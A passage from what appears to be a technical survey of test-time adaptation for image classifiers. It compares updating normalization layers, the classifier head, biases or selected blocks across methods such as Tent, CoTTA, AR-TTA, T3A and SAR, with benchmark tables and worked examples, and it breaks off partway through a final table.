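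The results on SHIFT-C also show drift building up. In the first new condition, cloudy days, recomputed statistics alone gave 89.1% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for Tent and 88.2% for CoTTA. By the last condition, foggy nights, recomputed statistics gave 83.5%, Tent 77.6% and CoTTA 66.2%. All three methods were tested on the same images, so harder conditions can't account for the widening gap. Despite its averaged teacher and restored weights, CoTTA finished 17 points behind recomputed statistics, which involved no gradient updates.

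Neither method was a good choice for this stream. The frozen network, with its original normalization statistics, averaged 93.5%. Both gradient methods started at a disadvantage because batches of 10 consecutive images gave poor estimates of the statistics.

### AR-TTA: reminders from the source data

Sójka and colleagues argue that updating only normalization layers doesn't give a network enough flexibility for varied conditions. Their method, AR-TTA, updates all the weights and protects them with a small memory of labeled source images. The memory holds 2,000 images by default, split equally among the classes. Because AR-TTA uses source images during adaptation, it isn't fully test-time adaptation.

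For each batch, AR-TTA works as follows:

1. The teacher, an averaged copy of the network like CoTTA's, predicts class probabilities for the test images.
2. AR-TTA pairs each test image with a random image from the memory and blends the two, using a random weight λ for the test image and 1 − λ for the stored one.
3. It blends the teacher's probabilities with the stored image's true label in the same proportions.
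4. The student takes a gradient step toward the blended labels, and the teacher moves slightly toward the student.

Each step thus includes some correct supervision. Making every prediction the same would conflict with the true labels of the stored images and raise the loss.

AR-TTA also avoids relying on statistics from small batches. It blends each layer's stored statistics with those of the current batch, giving the batch a weight based on

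β = 1 − exp(−γD),

where D measures how far the batch's statistics are from those the layer has been using. The method smooths this weight over successive batches. The setting γ controls how readily the statistics change. For a distance of 0.1, β is 0.63 with the γ of 10 that Sójka and colleagues used on CIFAR-10-C, but only 0.01 with the γ of 0.1 they used on their driving datasets.

They tested different sets of parameters within this method. CLAD-C, the second dataset in the table, contains images of objects cropped from real driving scenes, in the order the cameras recorded them. The network for CIFAR-10-C has three blocks of layers, and the ResNet-50 for CLAD-C has four. All figures are accuracies.

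| Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C, scales and shifts | CIFAR-10-C, all weights | CLAD-C, scales and shifts | CLAD-C, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 61.4% | 17.4% | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| First two blocks | 26.3% | 13.9% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| Last two blocks | 73.8% | 78.4% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Last block | 72.8% | 77.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| Whole network | 75.1% | 78.8% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

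Updating the whole network gave the best result on both datasets, but updating only the last two blocks gave most of that benefit. On CIFAR-10-C, updating only the first block hurt performance severely, particularly when all of its weights were updated. Updating those same weights did no obvious harm when the later blocks were updated too.

The advantage over updating only scales and shifts is probably smaller than it appears. Sójka and colleagues do not mention choosing a separate learning rate for the runs that updated only these parameters. On CIFAR-10-C, those runs reached 75.1%, almost the same as the 75.0% from recomputing the statistics without any learning. Tent, which updates the same parameters without using source images, reached 76.7% in the same setting. A better learning rate would likely have closed part of the 3.7-point gap.

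On CLAD-C, the choice of normalization statistics affected accuracy much more than the choice of parameters to update. With the averaged teacher and statistics from each batch alone, updating all the weights gave an accuracy of 71.1%. Blending in the stored statistics raised it to 83.8%, even without the memory of source images. By comparison, updating the whole network and updating only its scales and shifts gave accuracies 1.9 points apart.

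A further experiment gives better evidence that full updates benefit from source data. Sójka and colleagues added labeled source images to the losses of four existing methods and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The accuracy of CoTTA, which can change every weight, rose from 75.7% to 79.9%, which is higher than AR-TTA's. The other three methods, Tent, EATA and SAR, update only normalization layers and gained much less. Tent's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.3%, and EATA and SAR gained 0.4 points or less.

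This did not carry over fully to CLAD-C, where adding source images left CoTTA's accuracy at 72.6% and lowered Tent's by about a point. Both remained well below the frozen network's 81.3%. But the images did help with less common classes, raising CoTTA's accuracy averaged over classes from 44.8% to 51.0%.

The set of stored images can be small. Accuracy was about the same with 500 images as with 10,000, and fell slightly on CIFAR-10-C with 100. But updating the whole network takes more time and memory. Tent took 16 seconds and 506 MB to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images on an RTX 4080 graphics card. AR-TTA took 67 seconds and 1,098 MB, and CoTTA took 319 seconds and 1,532 MB.

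### Why the results disagree

The learning rate is the best-supported explanation. Changing it reversed the ranking on three datasets in the tests of Tent and CoTTA, and the gradient formula suggests that a full update should need a lower rate. The difference between parameter sets can also be small with a suitable method. SURGEON, the memory-saving method described earlier, did almost equally well on ImageNet-C when it updated all the weights and when it updated only the normalization layers.

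The loss probably matters too. Rusak and colleagues improved results by using robust pseudo-labeling with full updates, while Wang and colleagues reported a failure with entropy minimization. Robust pseudo-labeling is clearly less prone to failure when only the scales and shifts change. With ResNet-50 and a learning rate of 0.01, it gave an mCE of 76.3 after five passes through the data, compared with 131.2 for entropy minimization. It also did less damage in a full update of the small network with group normalization, where the average error was 19.6% instead of 20.3%. But Rusak and colleagues do not report a full update of ResNet-50 with the entropy loss, so it is unclear how much the loss contributed to their better result. The result on VisDA-C shows that entropy minimization does not always fail when most of the weights can change.

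Run length could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Five passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 2,000 updates. SHIFT-C required about 38,000, and CoTTA fell steadily further behind recomputed statistics as the updates accumulated. A full update may look safe on a benchmark only because the run ended before the harm appeared, but none of these comparisons tested the same full update at both lengths.

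The size of the shift is a plausible explanation for the VisDA-C result, but it does not fit other results well. Fog and blur may leave the learned filters useful, so that rescaling them is enough, whereas going from computer-generated images to photographs, as in VisDA-C, may require different filters. Rusak and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights of an ordinary trained network may be general enough to adapt through the normalization layers alone. However, AR-TTA did better on CLAD-C when it updated all the weights, even though the shift is mild and the frozen network was already 81% accurate. The full update also did the most harm under severe noise, which is a large shift. A larger shift may increase the need for new filters, but it also produces more wrong predictions to learn from.

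Network size explains even less. Rusak and colleagues say that full updates are possible on smaller convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, but they give no figures. Their WideResNet with 1.5 million parameters got worse under a full update, while the larger ResNet-50 improved. A vision transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50 did best with every weight updated, so the type of network may matter more than the number of weights.

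Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, found no consensus on which parameters to update and considered it impractical to try every combination in a large network. They froze all the original weights and inserted new trainable layers after each block. Each new layer multiplies every feature by a scale, adds a shift and applies a ReLU, so its trainable parameters are close to those Tent adjusts. Chen and colleagues report that this worked better than existing strategies that update some or all of the original parameters. Their method also learns its own test-time loss during training on the source data, so someone who has only a trained network can't use it.

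## Updating the classifier head

The classifier head takes the least computation to update of any part of a network, because backpropagation can stop there. The earlier layers run as in ordinary inference and keep their trained values.

Training the head on the entropy loss has nonetheless given poor results. Wang and colleagues found that updating only the last layer can help at first but then makes the network worse. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, training the head gave a mean corruption error (mCE) of 60.2, no better than recomputing the normalization statistics.

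### How the entropy loss changes the head

The head has a weight vector w_k for each class. It calculates the class's score as the dot product z·w_k, where z is the image's feature vector, and usually adds a bias. By the earlier formula for the entropy gradient,

∂H/∂w_k = −p_k (log p_k + H) z.

For the image with logits of 2, 1 and 0, one step with learning rate η adds 0.283ηz to the weights for class A and subtracts about half as much from the weights for each of B and C. The weights for the predicted class therefore move toward the image's features, whether or not the prediction is correct.

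An image's own contribution cannot change its predicted class, because the leading class always gets the largest increase. Any correction has to come from other images. If a second image has features z′, the first image's contribution raises the second image's score for A by 0.283η(z·z′). This helps if the second image belongs to A but the network scores another class slightly higher.

But the features of ResNet-50 are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, and neither is z·z′. So when the network assigns an image to A, the update raises the score for A, at least slightly, for every image that shares an active feature with it. If the network assigns most of a batch to A, the head shifts toward A for almost every image.

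### Lower entropy, same predictions

The head can also lower the entropy without learning anything about the images, by lengthening all its weight vectors by the same factor, which multiplies every logit by that factor. The table shows the effect on the same image, including what the cross-entropy loss would be if the image were labeled.

| Factor | Logits | Probability of A | Entropy | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct |
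|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.832 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.786 | 0.622 | 0.241 | 1.741 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.441 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 5.007 |

The prediction is A in every row, so accuracy stays the same even though the entropy falls almost to zero. If the correct class is B, the network assigns steadily more probability to the wrong class.

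The results in the table suggest that entropy minimization needs limits on its updates, at least for the head. Wang and colleagues considered such limits unnecessary for entropy, although they noted that earlier methods needed them because too much progress on a side task can interfere with classification.

Updating only scales and shifts does not fully prevent the class scores from growing, since the last normalization layer can enlarge them too. *ZeroSiam* measured the problem in a ResNet-50 with group normalization, using images with severe snow. Under Tent, the class scores grew rapidly and increasingly favored the same class.

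Other measurements also show confidence rising without a matching rise in accuracy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) studies methods that adjust a model's text prompt instead of its layers. In these methods, minimizing entropy lowered it almost as much for incorrect predictions (by 0.44 on average) as for correct ones (0.50).

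*ZeroSiam* makes use of this weakness. It inserts a trainable linear layer just before the frozen head and minimizes the entropy of the resulting predictions. A second term in the loss keeps those predictions close to the ones the network makes without the added layer, which it uses as its answers. The added layer changed faster and further on streams with a more uneven mix of classes, where collapse is more likely. *ZeroSiam* interprets this as the layer absorbing shortcuts that would otherwise affect the rest of the network. If so, a linear layer at the end of a network is particularly prone to learning shortcuts from entropy minimization.

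### Damage that the head cannot repair

Updating the classifier head can redraw the boundaries between the features it receives, but it can't recover information that an earlier layer has lost. If noise causes a cat and a dog to produce identical features, any head will give them identical scores. Unlike scales and shifts, the head can mix channels, so it could separate stripes from spots if the last layer had mixed them.

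A network with one hidden unit, ReLU(x), and a head that multiplies the result by 2 maps inputs of 1, 2 and 3 to outputs of 2, 4 and 6. If a corruption reverses the sign of every input, the hidden unit outputs zero for all three, so no change to the head can give them different outputs. Changing the weight in front of x from 1 to −1 restores the original outputs.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) analyze this problem for two-layer networks in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They describe changes to the inputs that tuning the first layer can correct completely but tuning the last layer cannot. For certain changes to the labels, the reverse is true.

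They also tested a method that updates the network without labels by minimizing the entropy of its average prediction over altered versions of one image. When they updated only the last layer and carried the changes over from one image to the next, accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on ImageNet-C, the same as without adaptation. Updating suitable earlier layers improved both.

When labels were available, the head was sometimes the best part to tune. One test reversed the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. The images and their features stayed the same, so only the mapping from features to classes had to change. Entropy minimization could not make that correction, because nothing in an unlabeled image indicates that its class has a new number.

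### Entropy on the head in four benchmarks

Corruption is a hard case for the head because it damages the features. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, tested a different kind of shift. In domain generalization, a network trains on several kinds of images and then has to classify a kind it has never seen. They used four benchmarks:

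- VLCS has photographs from four collections, in 5 classes.
- PACS has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, in 7 classes.
- OfficeHome has art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs of objects, in 65 classes.
- TerraIncognita has photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations, in 10 classes.

The network was tested on each domain (a kind of image or a location) after training on the other three. All the methods adapted online. Iwasawa and Matsuo chose settings such as the learning rate and number of steps using held-out images from the training domains, because a deployed system would have no labels for the new domain. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization.

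| Method | Part it changes | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 74.3% | 84.1% | 66.9% | 45.8% | 67.8% |
| Recomputed statistics | Statistics only | 71.3% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 42.3% | 66.5% |
| Tent | Statistics, scales and shifts | 75.4% | 87.0% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 68.0% |
| Entropy | Head | 72.4% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 42.4% | 66.4% |
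| Confident pseudo-labels | Head | 73.3% | 84.7% | 66.4% | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| Entropy plus diversity | Feature extractor | 61.5% | 84.6% | 68.0% | 33.8% | 62.0% |
| T3A | Head, without gradients | 76.0% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 44.6% | 68.5% |

Updating the classifier head to minimize entropy lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. In a separate test on networks without batch normalization, it lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks for both training methods that Iwasawa and Matsuo tried.

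The loss seems to be a large part of the problem. The pseudo-label method also updated only the head, but it learned from an image only when the network was at least 90% confident in its prediction. Its average was 1.5 points higher than entropy minimization's, though practically the same as with no adaptation.

A test with labels supports this explanation. Training only the head on labeled images from the new domain raised average accuracy on VLCS from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% from training the whole network. The existing features could therefore support a much better head, but entropy minimization did not produce it.

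Tent gained 0.2 points on average, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. It gained 2.9 points on PACS and lost 3.2 on TerraIncognita. Recomputing the normalization statistics alone lost 3.5 points on TerraIncognita, so the gradient updates to the scales and shifts probably did not cause the drop. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, Tent lost 4.8 points on the same benchmark, and recomputing the statistics alone again lost slightly more.

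Updating the feature extractor with SHOT's first two loss terms, entropy and diversity, worked on OfficeHome but lost about 12 points on both VLCS and TerraIncognita. The diversity term may be the reason, because it pushes predictions toward even class frequencies, and those two datasets have very uneven ones.

### T3A: a new head without gradients

The best average in the table belongs to Iwasawa and Matsuo's own method, T3A, short for test-time template adjuster. It treats the head's weight vectors as templates, one for each class, and replaces them with averages of test features. For each batch, it works as follows:

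1. Start a set for each class, containing the class's original weight vector scaled to length 1. Later batches continue with the existing sets.
2. Classify each test image with the original head. Scale the image's features to length 1 and add them to the set for the predicted class.
3. In each set, keep only the M entries with the lowest prediction entropy according to the original head.
4. Average each set to get a new template c_k, and assign each image to the class with the highest score z·c_k.

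Suppose a network has two features and original templates of (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. The first feature is stronger in the new domain. An image of A has features (0.98, 0.20) and an image of B has (0.60, 0.80). The original head classifies both correctly. Averaging each image's features with the original template for its class gives (0.99, 0.10) for A and (0.30, 0.90) for B.

The next image also belongs to B but has features (0.72, 0.69), so the original head narrowly assigns it to A. With M = 2, T3A adds the image to A's set and then drops it because its entropy is high. The new templates give it scores of 0.78 for A and 0.84 for B, which corrects the mistake. Without the filter, the image would have stayed in A's set and pulled A's template toward itself. Its score for A would then have been 0.85, and the prediction would have stayed wrong.

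T3A avoids two of the problems with entropy minimization. Each template is an average of vectors of length 1, so its length is at most 1 and the scores cannot grow without limit. The labels in step 2 always come from the original head, so a bad template does not produce more bad labels. If the original head is confidently wrong about many images, though, those images will still be averaged into the wrong templates.

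T3A improved average accuracy on all ten pretrained networks that Iwasawa and Matsuo tested, by between 0.6 and 2.2 points. Its lead over Tent depended partly on how they chose the settings, and Tent did about as well when they chose them using labeled images from the test domain. T3A has only one setting, M, and a poor choice of M reduces accuracy less than a poor learning rate does.

T3A gained much less than Tent on corrupted images. In *ZOTTA*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with a vision transformer on the highest severity of ImageNet-C. Average accuracy was 55.5% without adaptation, 56.9% with T3A and 59.6% with Tent. Tent collapsed to 2.3% on fog, where the unadapted network had 65.7% and T3A had 68.5%. Over the other 14 corruptions, T3A gained an average of only 1.3 points and Tent gained 8.9. A new head evidently helps little with most corruptions, but it avoided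 the collapse on fog.

T3A also saves a lot of memory because it needs no backward pass. In the same experiments it used 957 MB, compared with 5,166 MB for SAR, which updates normalization layers.

Results on other kinds of shift are mixed. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different hospitals, *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports a score of 62.3% both without adaptation and with Tent, and 70.0% with T3A. On ImageNet-R, T3A did not change the score and Tent raised it by 0.3 points.

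### One correct label per batch

Updating the head makes much more sense when some labels are available. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) studied a system that can obtain the correct label for one image in some of its test batches. They reasoned that a label gives reliable information about where the boundary between classes should be, and that using it only to update normalization layers would limit its effect.

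With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each class score is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. If the image in the running example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, belongs to B, the gradients are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, so a step lowers the score for A and raises the score for B. A step on the entropy gradient, which does not depend on the label, raises the score for A and lowers the score for B.

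Huzaifa and colleagues' method, WISE-ATTA, minimizes entropy on unlabeled batches by updating only the normalization parameters. When it has a label, it also updates the head. They tried applying the labeled update to other parts of the network, but updating the head gave the most stable results. With a vision transformer, updating the middle blocks gave highly variable results that were often worse. With ResNet-50, updating the deeper convolutional stages consistently increased the error. They suggest that updating deeper layers from a single label can distort what those layers learned in training.

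On the highest severity of ImageNet-C, WISE-ATTA with one label per batch of 64 had an error of 53.3% when it ran through all the corruptions without resetting the network, compared with 70.9% for Tent. Labels explain only part of that gap, since ETA had an error of 56.9% without them. With a reset before each corruption, ETA's error was 52.0%, almost the same as WISE-ATTA's 51.6%.

Labels also have to arrive promptly. When a vision transformer classified sketches of ImageNet classes and received labels for half of the batches, delaying the labels by 200 batches raised its error from 58.0% to 93.0%. The same delay raised a ResNet-50's error by only 1.6 percentage points. Huzaifa and colleagues attribute the increase to the network changing too much before the label arrives.

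### Tent, SHOT and T3A on brain recordings

Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, compared methods that each change a different part of a network: Tent changes the normalization layers, SHOT the feature extractor and T3A the head. The task was to classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) from patients who were not in the training data.

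The study used four pretrained models and five datasets. TUEV contains six types of events, TUAB contains normal and abnormal recordings, and CHB-MIT contains epileptic seizures. SleepEDF-78 and EarEEG both cover sleep stages, but EarEEG was recorded with electrodes in the ear, a placement absent from all four models' pretraining data. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Its figures are averages over the four models, calculated from the study's results.

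| Dataset | T3A | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUEV | +5.3 points | −19.3 points | −10.5 points |
| TUAB | −1.7 points | −20.8 points | −13.4 points |
| CHB-MIT | +11.1 points | −2.0 points | +0.2 points |
| SleepEDF-78 | −1.5 points | −18.2 points | −26.1 points |
| EarEEG | +2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.8 points |

Tent's results may be partly due to its learning rate of 0.001, four times the rate Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun used the same settings throughout because tuning them for each dataset would have required labels.

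T3A looks less successful on other measures. The study used three measures for each dataset and made 60 comparisons between each method and the unadapted models. The totals below count the statistically significant changes.

| Method | Better | Worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 13 | 32 | 15 |
| Tent | 2 | 49 | 9 |
| SHOT | 2 | 47 | 11 |

Ten of T3A's 13 improvements were in balanced accuracy. On TUEV, the largest model gained 9.5 points in balanced accuracy but lost 0.081 in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond chance. A likely explanation is that T3A discards the biases and the lengths of the head's weight vectors, which can reflect how common each class was in training. The new head would then predict rare classes more often. This helps balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, but can cause more mistakes on common classes.

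The largest gain came on CHB-MIT, where T3A raised one model's balanced accuracy from 55.2% to 74.1%. The model's ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores rank seizures above other recordings, barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. The original features already separated most seizures from the rest, but the original head had put the boundary in the wrong place.

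## Updating biases, only shifts, or only some layers

An update can change fewer parameters than Tent does. It can change only the constants that a network adds to its features, or only the scales and shifts in some of the layers.

### Why a bias before batch normalization has no effect

A convolution can add a bias b to each channel of its output. If a batch-normalization layer follows and computes its statistics from the current batch, the bias makes no difference. Let u be the convolution's output without the bias. Adding b raises the channel's mean from μ to μ + b and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, so

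x̂ = [(u + b) − (μ + b)] / σ = (u − μ) / σ.

For example, subtracting the mean from 1, 3 and 5 gives −2, 0 and 2. Adding a bias of 10 turns the values into 11, 13 and 15, and subtracting their mean gives −2, 0 and 2 again.

The gradient for b is therefore zero, so an optimizer could include these biases without ever changing them. The earlier formula for the gradient at the layer's input confirms this. When we sum it over all M values in the channel, Σδ and ∂L/∂β cancel, and the remaining term vanishes because the normalized values sum to zero.

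For this reason, the convolutions in ResNet-50 have no biases. The network's only additive parameters are its 26,560 shifts and the 1,000 biases in the classifier head, so a "bias-only" update of the feature extractor updates only the shifts.

The cancellation depends on batch statistics. If the layer uses a stored mean and standard deviation, changing b by Δ changes the output by γΔ/σ, and changing the shift could have the same effect. This also applies to the merged convolutions on microcontrollers that Rehan and colleagues describe, where the merged bias already contains the shift. Group and layer normalization subtract a mean taken over several channels, so they cancel only the part of the biases that those channels share.

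### What a shift can do without a scale

A shift adds the same amount to a channel for every image before the ReLU. With the scale fixed, changing the shift moves the threshold above which the channel passes through the ReLU. This can silence the channel or keep it active for every image, but it cannot amplify or reverse the channel's response.

In the earlier example of two images with opposite values in one channel, updating only the shift would have changed nothing, because the images' contributions to its gradient cancelled.

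The small network from the discussion of drift has two classes, A and B, and one channel for each. The table uses this network to show another difference between what shifts and scales can do separately.

| Update | Scales | Shifts | Probability of A, image of A | Probability of A, image of B | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.582 |
| Shifts only, equal | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
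| Shifts only, unequal | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.104 |
| Scales only | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

Equal shifts of 1 help because the ReLU no longer cuts off the negative values, which doubles the gap between the class scores. But 0.365 is the lowest mean entropy that shifts alone can reach while classifying both images correctly. Any shifts that lower it further put both images in the same class, whereas larger scales can keep lowering the entropy without causing a mistake.

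In this network, updating the scales alone cannot assign both images to A. Real networks don't have this limit because their shifts are nonzero. A two-channel example is also far too small to predict results on ImageNet, but it is a reason to doubt that updating only the shifts would be safer than Tent.

### Little direct evidence on shifts or scales alone

There is little evidence on the separate effects of scales and shifts under entropy minimization. Wang and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues updated both together, so their comparisons do not show how much each contributes.

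The best-known precedents used labels. BitFit (2021) adapts language models by training only their biases. TinyTL (2020) freezes an image network's weights and trains its biases along with small added modules. Neither result carries over directly to entropy minimization, because entropy, unlike a label, can't be used to tell when a shift is moving in the wrong direction.

Rehan and colleagues tested something close to a scale-only update. In a network with 8-bit activations, they adapted the single factor per layer that converts activations to integers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 50.4% to 50.0%, while correcting the mean and spread of each channel raised it to 71.3%. They explain that one factor per layer can stretch the range of values but cannot correct changes that differ between channels. Tent has a separate scale for every channel and has already recomputed the statistics, so this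 result provides little evidence about its scales.

### Tuning one block with labels

There is much more evidence on which layers to update. Lee and colleagues compared updating a whole network with updating one block of layers, which they call surgical fine-tuning. They started with a network trained on source data and fine-tuned it on a small set of labeled target images.

"Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts" sorts shifts into three kinds. Input-level shifts change how the images look, as corruptions do. Feature-level shifts keep the same classes but change the subgroups within them, so a vegetable class might contain different vegetables. Output-level shifts change how features relate to labels. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water, but only half of those in the target set do.

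The table shows accuracy on the target data. Lee and colleagues chose the best block using separate labeled images.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | No tuning | All weights | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, classes renumbered | Output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
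| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

On every dataset, tuning one block worked better than tuning all the weights, although the margin was under one point on two datasets. It was best to tune the first block for input-level shifts, a middle block for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts.

A controlled test by Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added noise to the weights of one block in a trained network and then tuned different parts. With noise in the first block, tuning that block gave 92.5% accuracy, tuning all the weights gave 87.8%, and tuning only the third block gave 48.0%.

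Their explanation is that a small sample cannot show which parts of the network should stay as they are. They prove that tuning the first layer can succeed where tuning everything fails, even in a two-layer linear network. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with v = b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, because x₂ was always zero in training. The correct function is x₁ + x₂, and the only target example has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and a label of 1.

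Tuning only the first layer raises b₂ to 1, which makes the output correct for every input. Tuning both layers also raises v, and with very small steps, training ends at v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. Their product is 1, so the output for the target example is correct, but an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 now gives 1.27 instead of 1.

The advantage of tuning only some layers depends on the training procedure. On Camelyon17, a dataset of medical images from different hospitals, tuning only the first layer of a vision transformer with plain gradient descent gave 95.6% accuracy, while tuning all the weights gave 92.3%. With the AdamW optimizer, the gap shrank to 96.9% versus 96.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, the gap also narrowed as the number of labeled images grew.

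### The same comparison without labels

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the choice of layers matters in the same way without labels. They used MEMO, which minimizes the entropy of the network's average prediction over altered copies of one image, with 32 copies per image.

Minimizing this loss encourages the copies' predictions to agree as well as to be confident. If one copy gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and another gets 0.1 and 0.9, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.325. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693, so making the predictions agree can lower the loss.

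The table shows accuracy at the highest severity. For CIFAR-10-C, "first block" includes the convolution before it.

| Weights updated | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
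| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When the model was reset after every image, updating all the weights worked best on both datasets. One step on one image does little lasting harm, so the extra flexibility helps. When changes accumulated across images, updating only the early layers worked better. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, updating all the weights online left accuracy at about 51.5%, the same as without adaptation, while updating only the first layer raised it to 68.1%.

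On ImageNet-C, updating the first block improved accuracy on all 14 corruptions tested. Updating only the first layer improved accuracy on 12 of them but lowered it from 55.2% to 46.5% on fog and from 53.3% to 48.9% on contrast.

The collapse to 1.8% probably overstates the danger of updating all the weights. On ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues used MEMO's original settings, which were meant for episodic adaptation. A learning rate that is safe for one step may be far too high when updates accumulate over 2,000 steps. On CIFAR-10-C, where they tuned the settings, updating all the weights online still gained about two points.

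These experiments also changed every weight in the chosen layers, not just the scales and shifts. Lee and colleagues tried freezing layers under Tent too, but did not pursue it, writing that this "did not produce expected results".

### Freezing the last normalization layers

Several later methods update Tent's parameters in only some layers. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which updates scales and shifts but freezes those nearest the output. In a ResNet-50 with group normalization, it freezes stage 4, which leaves 58% of the scales and shifts trainable. In a vision transformer, it freezes the last three blocks. SAR freezes these layers because, according to two earlier studies the paper cites, deep layers are more sensitive than shallow ones and more important to the original model.

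Freezing stage 4 rules out the collapsed ResNet-50 constructed earlier, which had scales of zero in four layers of that stage, but the model can still collapse. If the scales were zero at the end of every block in stage 3 and on that stage's first skip connection, stage 4 would receive the same input for every image.

SAR has three other safeguards. It skips images with high entropy, favors parameter values at which small changes hardly affect the loss, and resets the network when the average entropy falls suspiciously low. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* tests these safeguards one at a time but does not test the freezing separately. On images sorted by class, the transformer reached only 19.7% accuracy on snow with the first two safeguards, and 49.1% with resets added.

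In *POEM*, Yi, Deng and colleagues (2025) used Tent's loss to compare updating all the normalization layers with updating only the shallower ones. They averaged accuracy over four ImageNet-C corruptions: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, snow and contrast.

| Network | Shallow layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Vision transformer | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Updating the scales and shifts in all layers lowered the transformer's accuracy on snow from 24.4% to 10.7%. Updating only those in the shallow layers lowered it to 10.8%, so freezing the last layers' scales and shifts did not prevent failure, and updating them evidently had almost no effect here.

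Freezing some layers may help more with other losses. DeYO and ReCAP, for example, became less accurate when Jung and colleagues also updated the transformer blocks that these methods normally freeze.

Updating only the last layers works much worse. Zhang and colleagues restricted EATA to the normalization layers in the last two blocks of a vision transformer, which greatly reduced memory use. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 59.4%, compared with 66.5% for the usual EATA and 55.5% without adaptation, so the restricted version kept only about a third of the gain.

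Updating only the earliest layers is not always enough. In Sójka and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10-C, updating the scales and shifts in only the first block worked much worse than updating them throughout the network. Differences in the loss and the learning rate may explain why Lee and colleagues had better results with early layers. SAR freezes only the last few layers and still updates the scales and shifts in most of the network, which is a much milder restriction than updating the first block alone.

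Yi and colleagues' method, POEM, freezes the original last layers and adds a trainable copy of them. Both versions receive the same features from the shallower layers, and POEM averages their predictions. The table shows the effect of adding this copy to Tent, without POEM's other main component, averaged over all 15 corruptions.

| Network | Tent | Tent with a trainable copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 41.2% | 42.6% |
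| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| Vision transformer | 51.7% | 52.8% |

Adapting the last layers may therefore help somewhat when the adapted model's predictions are averaged equally with the original model's. But averaging two sets of predictions often improves accuracy by itself, so the gain may not come from the adapted layers.

### Choosing layers automatically

If the best layers to update depend on the distribution shift, a fixed rule such as "freeze stage 4" will sometimes be wrong. Maharana and colleagues treat adaptive parameter selection as its own category in their survey of continual adaptation. The published rules for selecting parameters use quite different signals, and most of the evidence for them comes from outside ordinary entropy minimization.

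| Rule | Signal for each layer | Data used | Result compared with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-RGN | Gradient size relative to parameter size | Labeled target images | 0.8 points higher on average |
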